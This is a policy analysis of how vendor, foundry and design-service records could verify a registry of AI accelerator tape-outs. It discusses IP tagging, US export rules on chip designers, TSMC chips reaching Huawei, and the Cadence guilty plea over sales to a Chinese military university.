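### How often royalty reports are wrong

IP owners can usually audit their licensees, and auditors' findings point to widespread under-reporting of royalties. Law360's *Survey Shows Massive Royalty Underreporting* describes a data research group's finding that the vast majority of patent licenses lead to under-reported royalties, worth billions of dollars in total. In *The Significance of Underreported Royalties*, Stewart and Byrd (2007) also concluded that licensors often collect much less than they are owed.

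On behalf of a government laboratory, the advisory firm Stout audited a company that makes tools for semiconductor manufacturers and had licensed the laboratory's patents. The audit produced more than $1 million in findings. The company had left whole products out of its royalty reports, though they were similar to those it reported, along with peripheral equipment and software. Omitted products matter to a registry because an undeclared chip would be missing from royalty reports in the same way.

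These sources probably overstate how often a typical chip company under-reports. Stewart and Byrd worked for Invotex, which sold royalty audits, and Stout sells them too. Licensors also tend to audit the licensees they suspect, so errors will be more common among audited companies. And the evidence mainly concerns patents. Two companies can honestly disagree about whether a patent covers a product, but it is usually clear whether a chip contains a particular processor core.

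Even so, under-reporting is common enough to make false alarms likely. IPWatchdog's *Are Your IP License Agreements Undervalued?* (2022) stresses that it has common causes other than fraud, and Stout lists mistakes, carelessness and ambiguous contracts. Large global companies are especially prone to carelessness when the royalty is a small expense. If an inspector found a chip in the registry but not in the royalty reports, the most likely explanation would be bad bookkeeping.

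To find a hidden chip, an auditor would have to compare the royalty reports with the licensee's sales records, warehouse stock and payments to foundries. A large payment for wafers that no reported product could account for would be good evidence of an omission. But audits are expensive, usually cover several past years, and can damage a valuable relationship. Arm's top five customers provide about 57 percent of its revenue, so it has good reason to be tactful with them.

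Unpaid royalties can be large enough for a vendor to care about. Smith and Cutress report royalties of about 5 percent for Arm's newer v9 cores and about 10 percent for its compute subsystems. At 5 percent, 10,000 unreported processors priced at $5,000 each would cost Arm $2.5 million. A well-funded project could avoid a dispute by reporting the secret processors as extra sales of a similar declared product and paying the royalties on them. Arm would receive the right amount and have no reason to complain. Only an audit that compared the two products would expose the deception.

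### How a tag travels from vendor to foundry

An IP tag avoids some of these problems because a foundry can read it from the layout without waiting for the licensee's report. Artisan Components, which supplied libraries of standard circuits, developed the method, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC championed it early on. The Virtual Socket Interface Alliance (VSIA), an industry standards body, introduced it as a standard in June 2000, after a pilot with Artisan, UMC, Arm and Mentor Graphics. Santarini reported in *Standard eases IP tracking for royalty calculations* (2000) that the standard was meant to help foundries and IP vendors account for per-chip royalties.

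Before delivering a block as finished layout, an IP vendor adds a few lines of text to the layout file, such as "& Vendor CompanyA", "& Product NewIP" and "& Version 1.3a". The ampersand marks the start of each field. A Metric field normally gives the block's area, which the parties may use to value the block. The text is stored in the same file as the shapes that make up the circuit, but it isn't part of the circuit.

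When the designer places the block in the chip, the tag goes with it. At the mask-making stage, the foundry runs a program that searches the complete layout for tags and lists the vendor, product and version of each tagged block. The program also has to count every copy, so if a chip contains two copies of a large block, each containing two copies of a smaller tagged block, the report should show four of the smaller one.

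TSMC announced in March 2001 that it was the first chip manufacturer to track IP through tags in the chip layout. Because it had its own mask shops, it could connect the tags to its order system (TSMC, 2001). It could warn a customer about an outdated version of a block before making the masks, and later work out how many good chips each wafer yielded. The system produced usage reports for the foundry's customer and the IP developer, according to EE Times' *TSMC launches royalty-tracking system for IP cores in chips* (2001).

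VSIA's *VSI Alliance Releases Hard IP Tagging Standard 1 2.0* (2004) made the standard more flexible by letting vendors put tags on any layer of the file and add their own fields. VSIA (2006) required more fields, including the block's owner, the process and the date.

Blocks delivered as code are harder to track. Synthesis mixes their gates with the customer's own logic, so the block is hard to locate in the finished design. *Soft IP Tagging Version 1.0* (2013), from Accellera, another standards body, adds a dummy cell with no function and no area to carry the tag through each design step. Design tools normally delete cells that do nothing, so the vendor marks this one as a cell they must not touch and gives it a name beginning "LEGALLY_REQUIRED_DO_NOT_REMOVE". Accellera has since let the working group lapse.

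TSMC still uses the method. It has its own version of the VSIA specification, the TSMC9000 IP Tag Specification, and says it draws information from customers' tape-out database. TSMC uses the results to see which blocks customers use, and posts summaries of each block's production record for customers who are choosing IP. By August 2023, TSMC's IP partners had supplied more than 60,000 blocks to the catalog.

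TSMC already keeps records that link tape-outs to the suppliers whose blocks they contain. An inspector could ask it for every layout with an HBM-interface tag and look for each one in the registry. The results would be available when the masks are made, a year or more before any royalty report.

The tags would help most against a foundry that was honest at first and later decided to hide tape-outs, because a usage report sent to a vendor puts a copy of the evidence outside the foundry. If TSMC had told an IP vendor in October that a customer had used its block in a new chip, deleting the tape-out from TSMC's files in December would not delete the vendor's copy. A foundry that stayed honest could simply list all its tape-outs. It is less clear how much vendors receive today. Under TSMC's 2001 announcement, reports on chip yields were subject to the customer's approval, and its current description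 mentions summaries rather than a notice to the vendor about each tape-out. An agreement that relied on notices for each tape-out would have to require them.

The 2013 standard has an optional field for a block's export-control classification, so tags were meant to serve regulators as well as accountants. It also permits user-defined fields, and one could hold a registry number. The vendor writes the tag before the chip has a registry entry, so the designer or the foundry would have to add the number at tape-out.

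### When the tag is missing

Accellera says that its tags are not secure and are meant for honest users. Anyone who can edit the layout file can delete the tag text, probably with a short script, without changing how the chip works.

Suppose the accelerator's designer deletes the tags from its HBM interfaces. The foundry's program finds the remaining blocks but reports no HBM, so the interface vendor receives no usage report. The vendor's contract and download records still show that the customer had the interface, but deleting the tags has destroyed the evidence that the customer used it. To the vendor, it looks as if the customer canceled its chip, which happens often.

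The designer could also replace the text with the name of a harmless block. A hash of the layout in the registry would not reveal the change, because the designer could edit the tags before computing the hash, and the submitted file would then match it. A digital signature from the vendor would expose an altered tag but not a deleted one, because there would be nothing left to check. The tagging standard has a field named Signature, but the example given for it is "tbd".

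A foundry could look for the block itself by using a program to compare each incoming design with reference copies from the vendors. Blocks delivered as finished layout for a given process have the same shapes in every chip that uses them, so a designer trying to escape detection would have to redraw a delicate circuit and risk breaking it. The check is even easier when the foundry inserts the block's full layout itself, because it must then know which block to insert. The comparison would be much less reliable for blocks delivered as code, because their shapes differ from chip to chip. None of these checks works if the foundry is helping to hide the chip.

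Many blocks never had a tag. According to an undated article on the industry site SemiWiki, every block that goes through TSMC's quality program receives a unique tag, but vendors outside TSMC's IP alliance can choose whether to use one. Companies that design their own blocks have no royalties to track and little reason to add tags. A missing tag is therefore very weak evidence that a chip doesn't contain a block, although a tag is good evidence that it does.

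### Which blocks point to an AI accelerator

Processor cores have the richest records but are the least useful for identifying AI chips. Arm's customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips, for everything from sensors to supercomputers, so the presence of an Arm core hardly helps identify what a chip is for. An accelerator may not contain one. Smith and Cutress point out that Arm had no high-performance accelerator design to license, and that its place in AI systems was in the processors that work beside accelerators, such as Nvidia's Grace. An Arm royalty report might therefore count the Grace processors but omit the Blackwell accelerators next to them. The small control cores inside an accelerator can be the designer's own or use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a license.

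Interface blocks are more informative because they reflect an AI chip's need to read huge amounts of data from memory and, in a large cluster, to exchange results with other accelerators.

| Block | In AI accelerators | Other chips that use it | Value as an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM interface | In most of those built for data centers | Some network processors, reprogrammable chips and supercomputer processors | Strong, especially if there are several |
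| Fast links to other chips | In nearly all those built for clusters | Network switches, server processors | Moderate alone, strong together with HBM |
| PCIe interface, the standard connection to a host computer | In most | Storage controllers, network cards, PC processors | Weak |
| Processor core | Often, but perhaps the designer's own | Phones, cars, appliances and most other complex chips | Weak |

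The number of HBM interfaces, as well as their presence, helps identify a chip. Nvidia's H100 uses five stacks of HBM, while other kinds of chips with HBM usually have fewer. A contract for an HBM interface may not state how many copies the customer will place on the chip, but a tag report would show the number. If the foundry's program found six HBM interfaces and dozens of fast links in one layout, an inspector could be fairly sure that the chip was an AI accelerator or something very similar.

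The opposite inference is unreliable, because some AI chips use cheaper kinds of memory or keep all their data on the chip. A designer might also accept slower memory to stay out of the registry.

Few companies hold these records. Synopsys is the largest supplier of interface blocks, with roughly half the market or more by most estimates, and Cadence is its main rival. Both also sell EDA tools, so either company's files alone may show that a customer licensed a layout tool, ordered an HBM interface for a TSMC process and asked for help with each. Smaller suppliers include Rambus, which sells HBM controllers, and Alphawave, which specializes in fast links and was bought by Qualcomm in 2025. Chinese vendors also sell interface blocks, but their records would be unavailable without China's consent.

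These shares exclude the interfaces that Nvidia and other large designers build for themselves. A new team would find it hard to build its own. The circuit that drives an HBM interface's signals is sensitive. Engineers have to tune it to one process, and they normally prove it on a test chip first. TSMC describes the same sequence for its IP partners, with a design review, a test-chip tape-out for major blocks and then measurements on the finished silicon. A company that built its own HBM interface to avoid leaving a record with a vendor would probably need at least one extra tape-out, which it would have to hide from the registry or explain.

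## Design-service firms and the foundry's checks on who designed a chip

A design-service firm that handles both a chip's layout and its manufacturing order holds information that is otherwise split among EDA vendors, IP vendors and foundries. But the firm also stands between the foundry and the chip's owner, which can hide who the owner is. The US government has responded to this problem by requiring foundries to establish who designed an advanced chip, and its rules are the closest thing to a registry that exists.

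### What a design-service firm has on file

How much the firm learns depends on when the customer hands over the work. Some customers bring only a specification, so the firm's engineers must understand what the chip will compute, and how fast, before writing any code. Others write the code themselves and deliver a netlist. The firm then does the physical layout, and it can still count the memory interfaces, measure the die and see that thousands of identical arithmetic units fill much of it. A customer with its own layout team might use the firm only to reach a foundry that has little time for small accounts. The firm may then know little beyond the process, the die size and the quantity.

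The customer usually pays an engineering fee in installments tied to milestones, and tape-out is typically one of them. If the contract also covers manufacturing (a "turnkey" arrangement), the firm buys the masks and wafers from the foundry, pays for packaging and testing, and charges the customer per finished chip.

Suppose the accelerator company signs a turnkey contract with a design-service firm in January 2027. The contract describes a chip with six HBM interfaces and sets a performance target. In September the firm sends the layout to the foundry, orders masks and invoices the company for the tape-out milestone. Early in 2028 the firm ships the first chips to the company's laboratory. From autumn 2028 it orders wafers every month and keeps delivery notes with addresses.

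An inspector with these files would hardly need the usage log, because a mask order and a milestone invoice from the same week leave little doubt that the chip was taped out. The files can also show extra production from a declared mask set, which EDA and IP licenses cannot, because a turnkey firm has to buy each wafer it resells. They would not show wafers that a customer quietly ordered from the foundry directly.

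Hiring a design-service firm also makes the other suppliers' records less useful. The firm normally uses one pool of EDA licenses for all its clients, so the EDA vendor's file contains the firm's name and the usage log mixes several chips together. The firm may also license IP blocks in its own name or use blocks it developed itself. An agreement that opened Synopsys's and Cadence's files but not design-service firms' files would miss many chips whose owners have no design team.

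### Five firms and their foundries

Global Unichip, a Taiwanese company, has the closest tie to a foundry. TSMC is its largest shareholder, owning about 35 percent, and makes the chips it designs. Alchip, also Taiwanese, relies on TSMC for manufacturing, but TSMC does not control it. Alchip has worked on AI chips for large cloud companies and, in the past, on processors for the Chinese company Phytium. VeriSilicon, based in Shanghai, uses several foundries and licenses its own IP blocks, so its files may include both IP-licensing and design-service records.

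Broadcom and Marvell are much larger American companies that sell their own chips and also design custom ones for others. Broadcom's best-known project is Google's TPU, the accelerator Google uses for its own AI models. Google designs the architecture, and Broadcom has supplied fast links, done much of the work of turning the design into a manufacturable chip, and dealt with the foundry. Marvell does similar work for Amazon. Neither company belongs to a foundry, although Marvell bought part of its custom-chip business in 2019 from GlobalFoundries, a foundry that had acquired it from IBM.

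Design-service firms advertise how many chips they have taped out, often by process. These totals should be more reliable than an EDA vendor's, because the firms themselves send many of the layouts to the foundry. An inspector would still want the underlying project list, which would give a date and client for each tape-out.

Global Unichip's files could be a weaker check on TSMC because TSMC holds a third of its shares and might press it to help conceal a tape-out. But Global Unichip is publicly listed, with its own auditors and many other shareholders, so a cover-up would need accomplices in both companies. The firms' location probably matters more. A government in Taipei that wanted to hide a chip could put pressure on both companies, but it would have much less power over Broadcom's files in California. Similarly, if VeriSilicon designed a chip for a Chinese client and a Chinese fab made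 it, all the direct evidence would be in China.

### How an intermediary hides the customer

Suppose a company that TSMC is barred from supplying sets up a small firm in another country. The small firm presents itself as a start-up and hires a Taiwanese design-service firm, which places the order with TSMC. TSMC's books list the design-service firm, and the design-service firm's books list the start-up. Both sets of records are accurate, but neither identifies the company that will use the chips. The start-up could even declare the tape-out, and the registry entry would match the supplier records despite giving a false owner.

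This deception is hard to maintain with the design-service firm, because its engineers have to discuss the chip's architecture for months with people who understand it. A start-up with eight employees may have nobody who does, in which case the hidden company's engineers would have to join the calls or write the answers. Their names can survive in file properties, meeting invitations and test reports. The design-service firm is therefore better placed than the foundry to notice a front company, but it also earns millions of dollars by finishing the project, which gives it a reason not to ask whether its customer is one.

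A foundry has much less evidence of what a chip is for. It receives the complete layout, but at tape-out it checks only whether the shapes can be manufactured. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. In the preamble to its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS wrote that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze confidential material such as a design file. Even a foundry that is allowed to read the file can find it hard to work out the chip's performance.

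### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 because of US export controls. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to a customer whose chip appeared to match the die. Press reports identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List, which names organizations that suppliers may not send controlled goods to without a license.

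Nobody has publicly established what TSMC knew. The company says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and in its annual report for 2024 it wrote that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips. It did know that a Chinese company had ordered a large die on an advanced process, because it had the layout, the mask order and the wafer orders.

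*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the usual figure: Huawei "allegedly" procured more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The figure probably counts dies rather than finished accelerators, and each of Huawei's later Ascend 910C accelerators uses two. Two million dies would fill about 33,000 wafers at 60 dies per wafer, the estimate for a die the size of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend die is smaller, so the true number may be lower, but this was clearly a major production run.

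If these accounts are right, a registry might not have caught the order. The tape-out was in TSMC's files under a customer's name, and that customer could have declared it. Any EDA and IP licenses in the same name would have supported the entry. The discovery came from a finished product on the open market, after large-scale production.

Two other checks might have worked sooner. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the cutoff, so a program that compared new layouts with Huawei's old ones might have found shared blocks, if the customers' contracts allowed such a search. An inspector could also have asked where the chips were going, since a design company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators ought to have visible customers or data centers of its own.

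### The January 2025 rule

The US rules reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan because the United States claims control over certain foreign chips made with American technology, software or tools. Before 2025, a foundry had to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. BIS concluded that this sign was too easy to avoid, because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. BIS also reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

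The new rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It requires foundries to presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centers (3A090.a in the regulations) if it uses the 16/14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, or has three-dimensional transistors. The foundry can't remove this presumption on the customer's word alone. It needs evidence about either the size of the packaged product or the identity of the designer.

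The size limit applies to the whole package. If the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted places, it can attest that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company on BIS's approved list, which began with 24 names, can attest to this instead. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Under the regulations, a chip's transistor count is estimated by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can make. A 300-square-millimeter die reaches 30 billion transistors on a process that fits 100 million into a square millimeter. Two 200-square-millimeter dies on that process would each pass alone, at 20 billion, but in one package they count as 40 billion. BIS chose these measures because a foundry knows its own process and a packaging company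 knows how many dies it puts together, so neither has to interpret the design.

The alternative is to show that the designer is "approved" or "authorized", two statuses with different requirements.

| | Approved designer | Authorized designer |
|---|---|---|
| How a company qualifies | It applies, US agencies vet it, and BIS adds its name to a published list | It has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in US export groups A:1 or A:5, mostly allies and partners, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS |
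| Who cannot qualify | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a group D:5 country | Companies located in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there |
| How long the status lasts | Until BIS suspends, changes or revokes it | Under the dates set in April 2026, through December 31, 2026, and after that for 180 days while an application for approval is pending |
| Foundry's quarterly report | Not required | Required |

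Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Marvell. Global Unichip and Alchip were not on it, although they could qualify as authorized designers because they are headquartered in Taiwan. VeriSilicon was not on it either and, as a Chinese company, could be neither approved nor authorized.

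Authorized status was meant to be temporary. The original cutoff was April 13, 2026, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31. BIS estimated that the extra time would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, which suggests that the list will eventually include dozens of companies.

### What a foundry must report

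The reporting duty applies to foundries that make controlled or presumed-controlled chips for authorized designers. As it stood in December 2025, BIS's *Part 743*, the section of the export regulations on special reports, required a foundry to give BIS the designer's name, address and contact person every three months. For each category of chip, the foundry also had to report who designed it, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold.

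The report comes with a form of 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Several could help identify a front company. The foundry has to check whether the designer lacks a website, whether public records contradict its account of its business, and whether it has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need. The foundry also has to check for overlap between the designer's technical leaders and those of a sanctioned organization. If any answer is yes, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

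The form works less well for design-service firms, because some of its warning signs are normal in their business. Their invoices may list a client as well as the firm, and the client may pay from a third country. A foundry that sees such answers every quarter could get used to dismissing them. The form includes a question about whether any other party to the transaction has its headquarters in China or another D:5 country. The answer would identify an openly Chinese client behind a Taiwanese firm, but not a Chinese owner hidden behind a German start-up.

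When two companies share the work of designing a chip, it isn't obvious which one the foundry should name in its report. The 2025 rule added five definitions, including those of a foundry and a packaging company, but it didn't define a designer. If Alchip lays out a chip for a start-up in another country, the foundry might name Alchip, the start-up or both. The report has one entry for the authorized designer and another for the designer of each chip, so a careful foundry could record both companies. A registry would do better to require both names, along with the name of whoever will own the finished chips.

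### The November 2026 rule

BIS tightened these checks in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Most of the rule concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changes what a foundry must know about a designer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as giving the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere.

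For many designers, a foundry generally can no longer rely on its own transistor count or a packaging company's, and the designer has to be approved or authorized. According to National Law Review (2026), this change applies if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Either condition is enough, so a foundry has to check both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters. The change covers both a Singapore start-up with a Japanese parent and a Japanese start-up with a Singapore parent.

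The rule also requires a license to transfer a controlled AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer has neither status. This affects some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot be authorized because Israel is outside the qualifying groups, so they need approval to avoid immediate disruption.

US rules already required a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now states that this phrase has always covered chips sent to someone else on such a company's behalf, including when the company was the indirect purchaser. This makes it harder for a foundry or a front company to argue that the delivery address determines whether a license is needed, but it gives the foundry no new way to find out who the indirect purchaser is.

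A Chinese designer placing an order like the one for the Ascend die could be neither approved nor authorized. By the area calculation, a die that large on a seven-nanometer process has more than 30 billion transistors, so the 2025 rule would already have required TSMC to treat the chip as controlled. Under that rule, a front company in Singapore could still have had a smaller die cleared through packaging, but not since November 2026. A front company in Germany could qualify as authorized through the end of 2026 by having its headquarters there and agreeing to the reports, as long as nobody discovered its Chinese parent. The main safeguard would then be the foundry's own investigation.

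Foundries appear to be taking the new rule seriously. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the number of shipments is unknown. If the report is accurate, a foundry can hold a customer's chips until it has established who designed them. A registry could impose a similar hold earlier, by forbidding a foundry to make masks until it has received a registry number.

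### How close the rules come to a registry

The approved list is a useful start as a register of designers. A candidate must give every name under which it does business and a full physical address, not just a post office box, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, a copy of the application requirements. It must also disclose its ownership and promptly report important changes. This information would be very helpful to an inspector trying to match a Synopsys license with a TSMC order, since the same company may appear under different names in the two files, but the published list contains only the names.

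The BIS system of approved lists and quarterly reports is much weaker as a register of designs. Nvidia appears on the approved list once, however many accelerators it tapes out. The quarterly reports name products, but they leave out approved designers, which include the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. As authorized designers win approval, their chips will drop out of the reports too. By the middle of 2027, unless BIS changes the dates again, the reports may cover little more than companies with recent applications. That makes sense for export control, which concentrates on customers the government does not yet trust, but a registry under an international agreement would need entries from every designer.

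The reports are also late, because they cover sales of chips rather than tape-outs. If an authorized designer taped out a chip in September 2025 and received its first chips in February 2026, the foundry's report was not due until May 30, eight months after the tape-out. A chip that was taped out but never sold would not appear at all. The reports contain no hash of the layout or other identifier tying a product name to a particular set of masks, so if a designer sold two different chips under one name, BIS would see only a larger quantity.

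The rules also have geographical gaps. They apply to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so a chip made in Arizona for an American customer and delivered inside the United States would ordinarily require no report. Other parties to an agreement would be unlikely to accept a registry with that exemption. A Chinese foundry that makes accelerators for Huawei will not send BIS quarterly reports on them either. To cover both cases, a registry would need its own reporting duty in both countries, and inspectors would need access to the design-service firms and foundries there.

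## The Cadence case: supplier records that named the wrong customer

An EDA vendor can also have the wrong customer name on an order. From 2015 to 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied a military university under the name of a design center for which Cadence's compliance staff later found no public records. The case offers a rare look at a supplier's files on a disguised customer, because Cadence has admitted the facts and the filings describe its emails, contracts and work orders in detail.

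### Fifty-six transactions

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, answers to China's Central Military Commission. The United States put it on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, for using American components in the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues the same day that sales to the university would now need a license, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025).

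Cadence already had a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The account dated from at least 2002, so nobody had to invent a front company when the restrictions arrived. The salespeople only had to keep using a name that was already in the database. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) lists 56 unlicensed transactions under that name:

| Transaction | Number | Value | First and last dates |
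|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sales | 10 | $22.0 million | December 2016 to June 2020 |
| Software sales | 17 | $2.6 million | December 2016 to June 2020 |
| IP sales | 7, including one attempt | $10.8 million | September 2015 to June 2020 |
| Hardware loans | 22 | $9.9 million | April 2017 to September 2020 |
| Total | 56 | $45.3 million | September 2015 to September 2020 |

Hardware, including emulators, made up 70 percent of the value, and software only 6 percent. An inspector who asked only for software licenses would have thought CSCC was a fairly small customer. About two-thirds of the total value dates from 2019 and 2020, so business under the alias was growing when it ended.

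The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives a total of at least 59 exports through September 2020. The plea agreement and the formal charge, the *Information*, both give at least 56, and none of these documents gives a reason for the difference. The order contains three further charges, for downloads by the Russian chipmaker Mikron, Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC after they were added to the Entity List. Adding these would give 59, but those companies were not part of the CSCC account, and SMIC's downloads took place in 2021. The figure of 56 is more reliable because the order gives a date and a value for each transaction.

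In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The criminal penalties totaled $117.8 million, including a $72.5 million fine and forfeiture of the full $45.3 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) announced a separate civil penalty. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was about $140.6 million, roughly three times the value of the goods.

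This account comes from the US government and Cadence, which promised not to contradict it. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reported that the university had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

### What Cadence's files contained

Cadence's customer database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. That address does not exist, according to BIS, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. The filings don't establish whether somebody mistyped the address or disguised it. A search for the exact address would have missed the connection to the university. Even a search that allowed for small differences might have failed before June 2019, when BIS added 47 and 109 Deya Road to the university's entry on the Entity List.

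The delivery and service records were much more informative. Cadence's subsidiary delivered hardware to campus addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders. In May 2020, engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another said it had no email or internet access. Cadence therefore had records of a site that could not have sent it call-home data.

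Other documents named the university. In 2014 a sales representative asked for letters inviting seven people "from CSCC" to training in France. The subsidiary addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay their expenses. It prepared similar letters after the listing. An order agreement in August 2017 named the university as a party, and a hardware agreement a year later named its procurement center. Some contracts listed the Chinese chip designer Phytium as the party and stated that the work would take place at the university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

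The records also contained evidence of what the customer was designing. A bidding document from August 2017 concerned "chip-level physical implementation", another term for layout. In a 2019 review of the account, the sales team planned strong support for the later design stages of a seven-nanometer project. Around the same time, the customer was buying IP blocks and borrowing more hardware. An inspector who saw all this would have had good reason to expect an advanced tape-out, although the filings do not show whether one took place.

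Despite the alias, Cadence's records still contained the products, dates and values of the transactions, and its support database listed professors with university email addresses. But the customer name on the account was false, and an inspector would probably start with that name when looking for a matching registry entry.

### Why the alias lasted

In May 2015, three months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China sent an email cautioning colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, describing the subject as "too sensitive". In January 2016 a sales executive told a professor that Cadence could use CSCC or any other name for future projects, and the professor agreed to CSCC. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email and send a new version without the reference to the People's Liberation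 Army.

A search for the university's English name would have missed the real name where it appeared only in Chinese. Romanized names create a similar problem. Tech Edition (2025) mentions that the Commerce Department also associated the university with the name Hunan Guofang Keji University. "Guofang Keji" is the romanized Chinese for "defense technology", so a search for "National University of Defense Technology" would not find it.

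The account executive had a strong financial reason to protect this business, because commissions potentially attributable to CSCC made up almost half of that person's total pay in 2020. For the three more senior employees in the plea agreement, the share ranged from 0.47 to 1.44 percent, so commissions gave them much less reason to protect it.

Senior staff had other reasons to keep the customer. In August 2016 a Cadence vice president for Asia Pacific complained that the company was losing business to competitors because it had stopped shipping new hardware to CSCC over a late payment. He described CSCC as a chip designer for TianHe, the supercomputer program that had put the university on the Entity List. When he described the connection again in June 2017, a senior vice president replied, "Let's sign them up." By September 2018 the regional vice president was tired of complaints from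 CSCC's chief executive, whom he called a good friend.

Finance staff came close to discovering the problem while checking whether CSCC could pay. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that Cadence had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without obtaining financial information. The manager had found nothing about CSCC in English, a colleague had found nothing in Chinese, and the main credit databases did not list it. A finance vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence's subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

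These employees were checking whether the customer would pay, so they could treat its lack of a public presence as only a credit problem. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but a customer willing to trade under a false name could also sign a false letter. Until 2020 Cadence had only one export control officer, who depended on salespeople to report warning signs about their own customers.

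Under a registry, an account manager who knew about a secret chip could likewise lose a large commission by reporting it. Delivery notes and technicians' work orders would be better evidence, because the people who write them need the correct location to do their jobs and probably have less to gain from the sale. Inspectors should ask for these documents as well as the customer list.

### The review that found the university, and the move to Phytium

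Cadence's compliance staff properly reviewed its customers in China only after BIS tightened its rules on military customers in 2020. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but they found university email addresses among its contacts and evidence of hardware on the campus. Cadence ended its relationship with CSCC on about September 10, 2020.

This is good evidence that supplier records can expose a false customer, because the reviewers used information that Cadence already had. They also acted before the government did. BIS sent Cadence an administrative subpoena in about February 2021, formally warned it about CSCC that November, and added CSCC to the Entity List in June 2022. But the review came more than five years after the university was listed, and Cadence did not voluntarily disclose the sales to the Justice Department.

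Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium. It checked that Phytium was a separate legal company with no addresses associated with the university, and obtained a signed assurance that Phytium would not let sanctioned organizations use the products in violation of US law. But CSCC's head had written to Cadence in early October to complain about the suspension, and had said that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium. The August 2019 testing agreement for the CSCC account had also named Phytium and listed the university's campus as the test site.

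The transfer could have made Phytium's connection to CSCC harder to find. A Cadence lawyer wanted every contact to have a Phytium corporate email address, and an engineering director planned to remove the remaining CSCC contacts as he moved the account. An inspector who saw only the updated database would have found a real company with verifiable addresses. Inspectors would also need the earlier versions and a record of who changed them and when.

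For Cadence's annual inventory audit that winter, the account executive gave the same university professor as the contact for both the CSCC and Phytium accounts. A colleague wrote that everyone knew the two were the same customer, but that the audit required two documents because the accounts had different names in the system. Cadence sent both documents in one email.

Cadence transferred software and IP to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021, but never transferred the hardware. It stopped doing business with Phytium on March 31, 2021, about a week before Phytium was added to the Entity List.

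### Would Alchip's and TSMC's records have helped?

The court papers do not name the companies that turned Phytium's designs into chips. Press reports in 2021 identified the design-service firm as Alchip and the foundry as TSMC. The university's name might not have appeared in either company's files, because Phytium could place its orders under its own name.

An inspector who compared Cadence's records with TSMC's and Alchip's at the end of 2019 would have seen that CSCC had received nearly $27 million of Cadence products since the listing, but might have found no TSMC tape-outs under CSCC's name. Phytium had tape-outs, and some of its engineers were downloading Cadence products through CSCC's account. Checking those engineers' names and email addresses against Alchip's project files would probably have linked the two companies, because Alchip had to discuss the designs with Phytium's staff.

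That would have been almost a year before Cadence moved the contracts. But Alchip's and TSMC's files might have added little about the university, which Cadence's own service records already identified. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, so the comparison could even have reassured someone checking only for sanctioned customers, since CSCC would have looked like the purchasing office of a legitimate chip company.

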